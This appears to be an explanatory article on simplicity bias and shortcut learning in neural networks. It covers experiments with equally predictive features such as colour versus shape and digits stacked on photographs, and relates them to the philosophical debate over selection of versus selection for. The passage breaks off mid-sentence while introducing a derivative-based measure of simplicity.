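# Simplicity bias and shortcut learning: how training settles between equally predictive features, and whether that is choosing

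## Equally predictive features and the question of what training selects

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions of their input when more complicated ones would fit the training data just as well. Shortcut learning is a related failure in which a network learns a rule that works on its training data and on standard benchmarks but breaks down under harder or different conditions. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many of deep learning's separate problems are symptoms of shortcut learning. In image recognition, for example, a network may recognize ducks by the water behind them. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rely mostly on surface texture, so they can classify a hairless cat with wrinkled skin as an elephant.

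Sometimes several properties of the data predict the label equally well. The data then provide no basis for using one property over another, but trained networks usually end up using the simpler one. How this happens is a technical question, but whether training *chooses* the simpler property is a philosophical one. Philosophers of biology have long argued over a version of it, because natural selection also acts on traits that always occur together.

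### How a network learns from labelled examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In image classification the input is a grid of pixel values and the output is a score that stands for a class. To train the network, engineers collect labelled examples and pick a loss function, a formula for how far the outputs lie from the labels. A common one is the mean squared error. With $N$ training images $x_i$, labels $y_i$ (say $+1$ for class 1 and $-1$ for class 2) and outputs $f(x_i; w)$ under the weights $w$, it is

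$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(y_i - f(x_i; w)\big)^2 .$$

Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient $\nabla L(w)$, which lists how fast the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and then moves all the weights the opposite way:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - h\,\nabla L(w_k).$$

The number $h$ is the learning rate. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains the minus sign. A small change $v$ in the weights changes the loss by about $\nabla L(w)\cdot v$, so among changes of a given size, the loss falls most when $v$ points against the gradient. The approximation is accurate only for small steps, so a high learning rate can overshoot the minimum, while a very low one makes training slow. In practice, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, each step uses the average gradient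 over a small random batch of examples instead of the whole training set. This variant is called stochastic gradient descent.

The loss depends only on the network's outputs and the labels, not on how the network computed those outputs. Two settings of the weights that give the same outputs on every training image therefore have the same loss, even if their outputs differ on other images.

### Features, shortcuts and spurious correlations

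A feature is a property of the input that helps to predict the label, such as the colour of an object or its shape. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, uses a formal version: a feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a single number, which represents the presence or absence of some attribute. The *predictivity* of the feature is the fraction of training examples on which the sign of that number matches the label:

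$$\alpha = P\big(y = \operatorname{sign} f(x)\big).$$

A predictivity of 1 means that the feature alone is enough to classify every training example correctly. With two equally common classes, a predictivity of 0.5 is no better than chance.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term *availability* for how easily a network can extract a feature from the input, which predictivity does not measure. They needed it because networks in earlier experiments had relied on one of two equally predictive features, and sometimes even on the less predictive one.

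Designers usually want the network to use a particular feature, called the *core feature*, which still predicts the label when conditions change. *DDB* (2025), a paper on countering unwanted correlations, gives the example of classifying celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset as blond or not blond. Hair colour is the core feature, but most of the blond people in the dataset are women with long hair, so gender and hair length also predict the label. A link like this, which holds in the training data but not in general, is a *spurious correlation*. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) describes such links as statistical but not causal, and notes that researchers often attribute networks' reliance on them to the relative simplicity of the features involved. A *shortcut* is an easily learned feature that predicts the label in training but fails when conditions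 change.

Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Hermann and colleagues treat "spurious" and "shortcut" as near synonyms, except that "spurious" tends to suggest an accident in a badly built dataset and "shortcut" a feature that networks learn easily. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, identify three definitions of a shortcut in use: a feature that fails when the data change, a feature with a non-causal link to the label, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes to the input can disrupt. A feature can meet some of these definitions and not others. For example, a water background in photos of ducks fails as a predictor when the ducks stand on grass, and it has no causal link to the label, but it may well remain recognizable after a tiny change to the pixels.

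### A tie between colour and shape

Suppose every training image of class 1 shows a red triangle and every training image of class 2 shows a blue square. Colour and shape each predict the label perfectly. This is a *tie*, meaning that two or more features predict the training labels equally well. It is also an *exact tie*, because colour and shape never disagree in training. In a looser tie, colour might give the right label for 90 images in 100 and shape for a different set of 90. The two would still be equally predictive, but they would disagree on some training images, and a learner could get information from those.

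In the exact tie there is nothing of the kind to learn from. Write $c(x) = +1$ for red and $-1$ for blue, and $s(x) = +1$ for a triangle and $-1$ for a square. On every training image $c(x) = s(x) = y$. A network that computes $c$ has a loss of zero, and a network that computes $s$ has a loss of zero. So does any mixture

$$a\,c(x) + (1-a)\,s(x),$$

whatever the value of $a$. Training accuracy is 100 per cent in all these cases. More images of the same two kinds would not help, and neither would a held-out test set from the same source, since it too would contain only red triangles and blue squares.

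A blue triangle shows which feature the network relies on more. It has $c = -1$ and $s = +1$, so the colour rule gives class 2 and the shape rule gives class 1. The mixture outputs $1 - 2a$, which gives class 1 if shape has more than half the weight and class 2 if colour does. Testing a network on inputs like this one, where the tied features disagree, is called a *conflict test*.

One conflict image is not always enough. Two colours and two shapes make four kinds of image, and the training data fix the answer for only two of them. Four rules fit:

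| Rule | Red triangle (in training) | Blue square (in training) | Blue triangle | Red square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red means class 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Triangle means class 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Class 1 needs both red and triangle | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Either red or triangle will do for class 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A network that puts the blue triangle in class 2 may be classifying by colour, or it may be putting only red triangles in class 1. The red square distinguishes these two rules, because only the colour rule puts it in class 1.

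*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) bases its experiments on this design. It calls the training set "diagonal" because, in a grid with colours along one side and shapes along the other, the training images fill only the diagonal. The test uses the remaining cells as well. With size as a third feature, a network can give a small blue triangle three different labels, each indicating that it used a different feature. In the paper's description, every setting of the weights that implements the colour rule fits the diagonal data, and so does every setting that implements the shape rule, but no setting implements both. A network that follows colour perfectly over the whole grid scores only $1/L$ when the experimenters mark it by shape, where $L$ is the number of classes. In the running example it scores one half, because it gets the red triangle and the blue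 square right and the two conflict images wrong. In the experiments with coloured shapes, the networks' answers mostly followed colour.

Whether colour is the shortcut in the running example depends on what the network is for. Colour is the shortcut if the designers want a triangle detector, but in a paint factory, where colour is what matters, the shortcut would be shape. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a feature as spurious if, during training, it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, and during deployment it carries none. By this definition an exact tie contains no spurious feature, because once the shape of a training image is known, its colour adds no information about the label. When a spurious feature does carry extra information in training, a network lowers its loss by using it, so some of its reliance on the feature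 is a response to the data. An exact tie removes that advantage, so if networks still rely more on colour, the explanation has to lie in the learner and in how colour and shape appear in the pixels.

### Why a learner needs a bias

Any answer a network gives to the blue triangle goes beyond its data. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell used "bias" for anything, other than "strict consistency with the instances", that leads a learner to prefer one generalization to another. Gordon and desJardins quote this definition and broaden it for their framework for comparing learning systems. The usual term today is *inductive bias*, which implies no prejudice or error. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards simple features or functions, under some stated measure of simplicity. Paren points out that researchers have not agreed on the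 measure.

Mitchell argued that a learner with no bias cannot generalize, and a counting argument proves it. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a short version in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of $m$ inputs, with $m < n$. Exactly $k^{n-m}$ functions agree with those labels. On any unseen input, these functions split evenly among the $k$ labels, with $k^{n-m-1}$ functions giving each label. For the coloured shapes, $n = 4$, $k = 2$ and $m = 2$, so four functions remain, and two put the blue triangle in each class. A learner that gave all four equal weight would have no reason to prefer either class.

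The coloured shapes may make this look like a trick of small numbers. Ebtekar and colleagues have a larger example. The task is to learn a function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers, and the data are that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Where does 0 go? The intuitive guess is that the function is $x$, and so 0 goes to 0. But

$$x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

with arithmetic modulo 19, fits the data equally well and sends 0 to 9. In all, $19^{16}$ functions fit, and they divide evenly among the nineteen possible answers.

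A rule from a small family is less likely to fit by luck, but this doesn't favor $x$ over the cubic. There are 361 straight lines in the family containing $x$, and 361 polynomials that share the cubic's two leading terms. The second family seems contrived, but Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the two cases are formally symmetrical without a prior preference for straight lines. The same counting argument applies if we choose a bias by its past success, because inferring a bias from earlier problems is itself a learning problem.

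The theorem counts all functions equally, so it doesn't rule out successful learning in practice, and the same paper takes it as an empirical fact that organisms and machines often learn well. But the theorem does imply that the data alone can't explain that success. Ebtekar and colleagues also observe that a rule for breaking ties among equally consistent hypotheses would correspond to an inductive bias. By that standard, a network that reliably puts blue triangles in class 2 has an inductive bias, whether it comes from the network's architecture, its starting weights or the update rule.

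The paper then applies the same argument to natural selection, using an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Each day brings one number, and a creature survives only if its function returns that same number. The first three days bring 4, 8 and 11, so every survivor's function returns those three correctly. On the fourth day a new number comes up. If the original population contained every function in equal proportion, one in nineteen survivors lives through it, which is no better than chance. If simple functions such as $x$ were more common at the start, more of the survivors live through it. Selection over the first three days removed the creatures that failed but did not distinguish among those that passed, so the survival rate on day four depends on the make-up of the original population.

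### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober uses a toy to illustrate the puzzle, which he described in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection* and again in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010). The toy is a closed container with several disks inside, one above another, and each disk has smaller holes than the one above it. The container also holds balls whose size and colour always go together. The red balls are the largest, the yellow ones are smaller and the green ones are the smallest. If you turn the container upside down and shake it, all the balls collect at one end. If you then turn it upright and shake it again, only the green balls fall to the bottom.

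If success means reaching the bottom, there was *selection of* green balls and of small ones, since they are the same balls. But there was *selection for* smallness only, because the holes let balls through by size, regardless of colour. Sober defines selection in living things the same way. There is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having that trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. Selection of a trait requires only that organisms with the trait be fitter on average, for whatever reason. For example, hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Sober thinks there may well have been selection for pumping and none for the noise, even though every animal with one trait had the other.

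In *Against Darwinism*, the philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor denied that natural selection can support this distinction. He starts with frogs that snap at flies. Suppose that all the small black dots around the frogs are flies. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at black dots then catch the same meals and leave the same number of offspring, and selection works only on such actual results. To say that frogs were selected *for* catching flies is to claim also that frogs that snapped at dots would have lost out if most of the dots had been pellets, a situation that never arose.

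Fodor could think of two things that might make such a claim true, a mind and a law of nature. A grandmother who breeds zinnias for their price is selecting for price and not for big roots, even if the zinnias with the biggest roots always fetch the most, because price is what she has in mind. A law could also make the claim true if it specified which trait wins in every possible contest. But natural selection has no mind, and Fodor doubted there were any such laws because whether a trait helps its owner depends so heavily on circumstances. In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), he and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini stated outright that natural selection "cannot distinguish between coextensive phenotypic traits", meaning traits that exactly the same organisms have. Sober records that Fodor later denied this was the book's thesis and said the book had argued only against a *theory* of selection for.

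Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, answered that "selection for" is a causal notion, and that there are facts about causes even where two traits always occur together. Experimenters can also separate the traits on purpose. They could muffle a heart while it keeps pumping, or stop the pumping and keep the noise, and see which animals do worse. Sober also pointed out that Fodor had conceded in a note that the toy sorts by one property and not the other because of the structure of its mechanism, which is neither a mind nor a law.

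A conflict test resembles Sober's experiments, since it separates two properties that training kept together. It shows which feature the finished network uses, but whether training selected for the use of that feature is a further question. Here the toy and the coloured shapes differ. In the toy, a ball's colour does nothing to get it through a hole. When colour and shape are equally predictive, a network that uses colour gets its low loss by using colour, and a network that uses shape gets the same low loss by using shape. Something other than the loss must therefore explain why training so often ends with colour, and by Mitchell's definition that something is an inductive bias. An inductive bias is no more a mind than natural selection is, but it is part of the mechanism's structure, which was enough for Fodor in the case of the toy. It remains open whether an inductive bias supplies the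 chooser that Fodor found missing in nature or merely settles the tie.

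## Experiments in which equally predictive features compete

In 2020 two groups built datasets with competing features and tested which ones networks used. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, worked mainly with lists of numbers because these let them set exactly how complex each feature was. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used pictures of coloured and textured shapes, and examined the networks' internal activity as well as their answers. In 2021 Scimeca and colleagues ran the diagonal design on three kinds of network and compared the weight settings that follow colour with those that follow shape, size or orientation. Networks usually relied on one feature, and it was usually the same one from run to run. Researchers were still reproducing the main results in 2026, but they have also found that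 the results weaken when the features are not exactly equally predictive or are closer in difficulty.

### Linear and slab coordinates

Each input in Shah and colleagues' synthetic data is a list of numbers, called coordinates, which serve as the features. In a *linear* coordinate, class 1 has values between 0.1 and 1 and class 2 has values between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut at zero separates them. In a *slab* coordinate, the two classes alternate along the number line. A 5-slab coordinate has five regions, so a classifier needs four cuts to get every example right, and a 7-slab coordinate needs six. Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the number of cuts it requires.

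Their main dataset has 50 coordinates, one linear and 49 of the 5-slab kind. Any one of them predicts the label perfectly. Before training, the experimenters randomly rotated the data so that no coordinate had its own input to the network.

To find out which coordinates a trained network used, they scrambled some of them, replacing each example's value for a coordinate with the value from another example picked at random. A scrambled coordinate still takes realistic values but no longer carries any information about the label. If a network relies only on the linear coordinate, scrambling that coordinate should reduce its accuracy to chance, and scrambling all 49 slabs should leave its accuracy unchanged.

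The networks relied on the linear coordinate alone. Shah and colleagues scored them by how well their outputs ranked examples of one class above those of the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all scored about 0.5 with the linear coordinate scrambled and 1.0 with every slab scrambled. Scrambling the slabs barely changed the output scores, so the networks were about as confident when the 49 slab coordinates were random as when all the features agreed. With 249 slab coordinates and one linear one, a network with 2,000 hidden units still relied on the linear one alone.

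The networks could learn slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear coordinate and kept the number of training examples the same, the networks reached 100 per cent accuracy using the slabs. In another dataset, with a single 5-slab coordinate among many 7-slabs, the networks relied on the 5-slab alone. Since they had passed over 5-slabs when a linear coordinate was available, this suggests that whether networks use a feature depends on how simple it is compared with its rivals.

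Shah and colleagues tested what happens when the competing features are equally simple, using a dataset made up entirely of 5-slab coordinates. Networks with different random starting weights ended up relying on different coordinates, so the starting weights determined the outcome more or less arbitrarily. In contrast, when a linear coordinate competed with slabs, networks relied on the linear one every time.

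Shah and colleagues tried three optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates), four activation functions, two standard regularization methods, and starting weights from a tenth to ten times the usual size. In each case the networks still relied only on the linear coordinate. The bias was weaker when training started from a network that already used slabs. After further training on data with a linear coordinate, that network used both kinds of feature. But when the starting weights were a mixture of the slab network's weights and random ones, with the slab network contributing half or less, the trained network generally relied only on the linear coordinate.

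Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem about a smaller version of the problem. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the first two coordinates are

$$x_1 = y, \qquad x_2 = \left(\frac{y+1}{2}\right)\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The linear coordinate $x_1$ equals the label. The slab coordinate $x_2$ is 0 in class 2 and either $+1$ or $-1$ in class 1, so it determines the label too, but only with two cuts. The remaining $d-2$ coordinates are noise. The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer that starts from small random weights. With high probability, after a number of gradient steps that does not grow with $d$, the network classifies nearly all new examples correctly, and its weights on the linear coordinate are roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the slab. The slab weights hardly move from where they started. The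 theorem covers only one hidden layer and one slab coordinate, but within that setting it rules out the possibility that the experimenters had simply picked unlucky training settings.

### The margin that the networks gave up

A network that uses only the linear coordinate can have the same loss as one that uses all 50 coordinates, but their margins differ. The *margin* is the smallest distance an input has to move before the classifier's prediction changes. Suppose a classifier takes a majority vote among 50 coordinates, and changing any coordinate's vote means moving it by at least $g$. To overturn the majority, at least 25 coordinates have to change, so the input has to move at least $g\sqrt{25} = 5g$. If a classifier uses only the linear coordinate, its prediction changes once the input moves about $g$. The margin advantage of using every coordinate grows with the square root of their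 number.

The slabs were therefore more robust as a group, but the networks did not use them and so lacked that robustness. Shah and colleagues confirmed this by searching for a single small change that would make a network answer wrongly on most inputs. In the 50-coordinate data, 99.6 per cent of the change they found was in the linear coordinate. The same change also worked on networks with other architectures, as expected if they all rely on the same feature.

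An ignored feature can also be more robust on its own. The theorem still holds when the gap between the classes is much wider in the slab coordinate than in the linear one. In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues combined ten 5-slab coordinates with ten 7-slab coordinates whose gaps were three times as wide. The best possible margin was 0.30 for a classifier using only the 5-slabs and about 0.62 for one using all the coordinates. They then used adversarial training, which alters each training input in the most damaging way possible within a fixed distance and so should favour a wide margin. Networks with 1,000 units per layer withstood alterations up to a distance of 0.25 using only the 5-slabs. At distances of 0.30 and above, they would have needed the 7-slabs, but training failed, with accuracy at 50 per cent.

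This kind of robustness concerns small changes to the input, and does not guarantee that the slabs would still predict the label under new conditions.

### Digits stacked on photographs

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on images by stacking handwritten digits from MNIST on top of small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. One class had a 0 above a car, and the other had a 1 above a truck. They trained four standard convolutional networks on 50,000 of these pairs. Scrambling the photographs left the score at 1.00, but scrambling the digits lowered it to between 0.50 and 0.54. The results were similar with other digits and with aeroplanes and ships in place of cars and trucks.

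The digit and the vehicle both agree with the label in every image, so they are equally predictive. But the photographs are slightly harder to classify. GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4 per cent accuracy on new images when it trained on the photographs alone. This gives the digits a slight advantage, but it hardly explains why the networks made no use of the photographs at all.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, replicated the result with a four-layer fully connected network trained on the same kind of images. In a conflict test, swapping in the other class's digit while keeping the label raised the error to nearly 100 per cent, while swapping the photograph instead left it unchanged. Yunis also tried Muon, a recent optimizer that gives relatively more weight to less prominent directions in the gradient, but the network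 still did not use the photographs.

Ease of learning is a better explanation for why the digits win than their position in the image. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) varied the difficulty of the two halves while always keeping the shortcut on top. The experimenters then blanked out the upper half to measure reliance on the lower one. Accuracy stayed above 98 per cent when the upper half had been harder to learn, and fell to about 50 per cent when it had been easier.

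*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a weakness of blanking. A black square looks more like a 1 than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels, so a network may still base its prediction on the blanked half. A score of 50 per cent is good evidence that the network depends on the upper half, but it doesn't show how much the network has learned about the lower half.

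### When the simpler feature predicts less well

When two features are equally predictive, preferring the simpler one does not worsen performance on the training data. Both 2020 studies also tested cases where the simpler feature was less predictive.

Shah and colleagues blurred the linear coordinate so that no classifier using it alone could exceed 95 per cent accuracy. Each of the other 49 coordinates was a 7-slab that predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained without the linear coordinate, on the same 40,000 examples, learned the slabs and reached about 100 per cent accuracy. Networks trained with it reached 94 to 95 per cent on test data, and their accuracy fell to chance when it was scrambled. These were the best results from a search over 180 combinations of training settings for each network, but Shah and colleagues warned that they do not rule out a variant of gradient descent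 that does better.

Accuracy on the *training* data was higher, between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent. The networks had fitted most of the blurred examples without using the slabs, presumably by memorizing them one at a time. So even here, a linear rule with memorized exceptions came close to matching the training loss of a slab rule. But memorization doesn't fully explain why the networks failed to learn the slab rule. When a stronger penalty on large weights prevented memorization, training and test accuracy both stayed at 95 per cent even after 10 million updates, so the networks still had not found the better rule available in the data.

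Hermann and Lampinen measured how much less predictive an easy feature could be than a difficult one before a network stopped relying on it. Their inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. The first half of each string carried the easy feature, which a single layer of weights can extract. The second half carried the difficult one, based on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. XOR needs more than one layer because neither condition alone helps predict the answer. The difficult feature gave the right label 90 per cent of the time, and the experimenters varied the easy feature's accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent. To measure reliance on one feature, they used test data in which the other was no longer predictive. The network relied on the difficult feature when the easy one's accuracy was close to 50 per cent. At 80 per cent, it already relied more on the easy feature,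 even though the difficult one was still more predictive.

That experiment used only 256 training examples, and the amount of data matters a great deal. Paren ran a similar experiment in October 2026 with parity features, where the label depends on whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. Features with more bits are harder to learn. One feature had eight bits and was 85 per cent predictive, while the other had between six and twelve bits and was 50 to 100 per cent predictive. With 80,000 training examples or more, both a plain fully connected network and a Transformer (the architecture behind current language models) learned to use the more predictive feature in every combination. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that networks move from simple shortcuts to more complex features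 as the amount of data grows.

In another of Paren's experiments, five easy features were each 60 per cent predictive and one harder feature was perfectly predictive. With 8,000 examples, the fully connected network and the Transformer both fitted the training data almost completely, but they struggled to use the perfect feature once it had ten or more bits, or fourteen or more when the easy features were at their easiest. Training on fresh data at every step improved the fully connected network but often made the Transformer worse. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that Transformers tend to learn simpler functions of binary inputs than LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, and can fail to learn from noisy features as a result.

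The preference for less predictive features seems to result at least partly from limited data and training time. When two features are exactly equally predictive, however, adding data does not make either one more predictive than the other.

### Colour, shape and texture

For their image experiments, Hermann and Lampinen made 100,000 images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. To make two of these features equally predictive, they matched them perfectly in the training set, so that, for example, every triangle was red and every trapezoid orange. The third feature varied freely. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, then froze each one and trained a *decoder*, a simple linear classifier, to predict a feature from the activity of one of the network's layers.

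When colour and shape predicted the labels equally well, colour was almost perfectly decodable after training and shape much less so. When shape and texture were equally predictive, shape was easier to decode. In some layers, the less decodable feature was even harder to decode than before training, although it predicted every label.

The order of preference matched how easily each feature could be decoded before any training. Random weights still turn different images into different patterns of activity, so a decoder can often recover features from an untrained network. Colour was the easiest to decode, then shape, then texture. In the binary strings, the easy feature was also more decodable than the XOR feature before training. Hermann and Lampinen suggested that examining an untrained network could help predict, with little compute, which features it will come to use. The match appeared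 in two architectures and in an unrelated kind of data, which makes luck a less likely explanation, although the visual ordering covered only three features.

Scimeca and colleagues made four features equally predictive. They added colours to a set of images of simple shapes on a black background, then built a "diagonal" training set in which colour, shape, size and orientation each took three values and always varied together. They trained a plain feedforward network, a small convolutional network (ResNet20) and a Vision Transformer, each from ten random starting points.

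Colour was the dominant feature in all three architectures, with little variation between starting points. The networks scored close to 100 per cent when their answers over the whole grid were marked by colour. The feedforward network and the Transformer scored about 33 per cent when marked by any other feature, which is the score expected from relying only on colour with three classes. ResNet20 also responded to size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the experimenters removed colour from the set of equally predictive features, size became dominant.

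They then trained ResNet20s of different widths on each feature by itself, to find the smallest network that could fit the labels with less than 1 per cent error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. None of the networks they tried could fit the orientation labels that closely, so the figure for orientation was above 273,000. ResNet20 had preferred the features in this same order.

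Scimeca and colleagues also tested whether training returns to a feature after a network's weights are moved. They first trained a network on the full grid with, for example, orientation as the label, so that it used orientation. They then moved its weights a certain distance in a random direction and trained it again on the diagonal set, where all the features were equally predictive. The network kept using orientation only if the move was small. After larger moves, training led to colour. Networks that started from a colour solution returned to colour even after large moves. The region from which training returns to a given feature, its *basin of attraction*, was largest for colour, followed by shape, size and orientation. This matches the order of preference except that shape and size are swapped.

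The experimenters also found continuous paths through weight space from a colour network to an orientation network, along which the training loss stayed close to zero. Somewhere on such a path the network switches from following colour to following orientation, but the switch can't be located from the loss. On the path they plotted, the network followed colour until close to the orientation end. Whether training finds colour solutions because there are so many of them is a question about mechanism.

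These results depend on which colours and shapes the experimenters chose, so they do not show that networks prefer colour to shape in general. Bright red and bright blue differ at every pixel of an object, but two slightly different reds would presumably give colour much less of an advantage. Experiments on availability have since varied these choices deliberately.

The results were least clear for photographs of faces. Scimeca and colleagues used a collection of 33,488 images labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, and trained networks on images in which the three labels varied together. The networks preferred ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no single feature dominated. They classified these images almost perfectly, yet none of the three features accounted for that performance, so Scimeca and colleagues suspected an additional cue that nobody had labelled. A conflict test can compare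 only the features that experimenters have thought to vary, which is a much more serious limitation with faces than with coloured triangles.

### Encoding a feature and relying on it

A network *encodes* a feature if a decoder can read it from the network's internal activity. It *relies on* the feature if changing the feature changes the output. The scrambling and conflict tests measure reliance, and Hermann and Lampinen's picture experiments measured encoding. Encoding and reliance often occur together. In the binary strings, the difficult feature was decodable only when the network was using it, and more powerful decoders did little better. But the easy feature remained fairly decodable even when it predicted nothing.

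Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a network can also encode a useful feature but hardly rely on it. They trained ResNet-20 on stacked images with a 0 or 1 in the upper half. The lower half showed digits (7 or 9), clothes (a coat or dress) or vehicles (a car or truck). When the upper digit agreed with the label in every training image, their results matched those of Shah and colleagues. Accuracy was 0 per cent in the worst of the groups where the two halves conflicted. They then trained a new linear classifier on the activity of the last convolutional layer, using images in which the halves were no longer correlated. This classifier recovered the lower half with high accuracy for digits and clothes. In those cases, the network had encoded the feature, but its final layer had given it too little weight to affect the answer. The lower half was much harder to recover when it showed cars and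 trucks.

Other results on digits and vehicles were similar. Yunis trained decoders on the middle layers of networks that did not use the photographs, and the decoders distinguished cars from trucks with about 65 per cent accuracy. Yunis noted that this figure was probably inflated, because the decoder was nearly as powerful as the network. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) describes a similar test at intervals during training, and longer training did not weaken the bias. So Shah and colleagues' most extreme result, in which the unused feature leaves little trace inside the network, seems to require both that the features be exactly equally predictive and that one be much harder to learn than the other.

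Weak encoding is not a reliable sign of disuse either. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network that had to report an easy feature and a hard one separately. It did so perfectly on new data, so it plainly used both. Yet the easy feature accounted for more than 50 per cent of the variation in the layer just before the output, and the hard feature for only about 5 per cent. This was partly because the network learned the easy feature first, and training it on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reported the original experiments, found similar imbalances depending on how common a feature was in the data and where it came in the output.

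A network that "learned colour rather than shape" may never have encoded shape, or it may have encoded shape but given it almost no weight in the output. Kirichenko and colleagues could undo the second outcome by retraining a single layer. In the first, that layer would have no information about shape to use.

### Looser ties and real photographs

Features in real data seldom agree in every example, and a few exceptions can change the result considerably. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated their stacked-image experiments with the upper digit matching the label in 99 or 95 per cent of the training images, while the lower half always matched. Exceptions in one image in a hundred were enough for the networks to learn the lower half well. A decoder could recover it almost as accurately as a network trained on the lower half alone, even for cars and trucks.

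This seems to conflict with Shah and colleagues' finding that networks relied on a 95 per cent predictive linear coordinate over perfectly predictive slabs. The experiments differ in at least two ways. The 7-slabs may be harder to learn relative to the linear coordinate than photographs of vehicles are relative to digits. The exceptions also differ, because Shah and colleagues' blurred examples lie close to the boundary of the linear coordinate, where it gives only a weak signal, whereas a clear 0 above a truck contradicts the digit rule. Neither study tested which difference matters.

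Kirichenko and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, where the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. They varied how often the background matched the bird in training, then tested the networks on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey. The figures are each network's accuracy on the group of images where it did worst.

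| Background matches bird in training | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even after training on images where bird and background predicted the label equally well, the network recognized the birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. On ordinary images it relied heavily on the background but not exclusively, since exclusive reliance would have brought accuracy on the worst group close to zero. However, the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, so it may already have been able to recognize birds. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a pretrained network retains than of what training on tied features produces from scratch. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) gives further evidence that reliance comes in degrees, since the pattern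 of a network's mistakes reveals some reliance on the true object even when a spurious feature is present.

The evidence is hardest to interpret for ordinary photographs. Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured shape over texture, whereas networks trained on ImageNet seem to rely mostly on texture. The two results are compatible because the training data and the measurements differ. Hermann and Lampinen cite earlier work in which shape was easier to decode than texture from the convolutional layers of a network trained on ImageNet.

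Even the texture result has been questioned. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that a conflict test measures which feature dominates when two disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) measures this dependence by suppressing one feature at a time, for example by shuffling image patches to disrupt shape or by removing colour, and recording how far accuracy falls. A network could follow texture whenever it conflicts with shape and still lose more accuracy without shape, since the two rarely conflict in ordinary photographs.

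## What makes a feature simple

Researchers studying competing features have defined "simple" in several ways. Shah and colleagues counted the cuts a classifier needs, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest network that could fit a feature's labels, and Hermann and Lampinen tried to decode features from untrained networks. Paren lists these definitions and several others, and expects them to usually agree, except on specially constructed functions, because each reflects roughly how much information it takes to describe a function. These exceptions matter because much of the evidence for simplicity bias comes from specially constructed functions.

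*A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) distinguishes the complexity of a model from the complexity of the function it computes. A model's complexity limits how complex its function can be, but a complex model can still compute a simple function, as when a network with millions of weights sorts images by redness. Simplicity bias concerns the complexity of the function.

### Cuts, derivatives and directions

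Shah and colleagues measure a feature's complexity by the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that feature alone. Noise doesn't make a feature more complex by this measure, because the boundary only has to match the best accuracy the noise allows. Their blurred linear coordinate therefore still needs only one piece. This definition separates simplicity from predictivity, but as Paren points out, it is hard to apply outside toy datasets. For example, nobody knows how many linear pieces it takes to separate cars from trucks in pixel space.

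A second measure looks at how sharply a function bends. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) starts from findings that networks struggle to learn functions with large high-order derivatives, and proposes, for a function $f$ of one variable,

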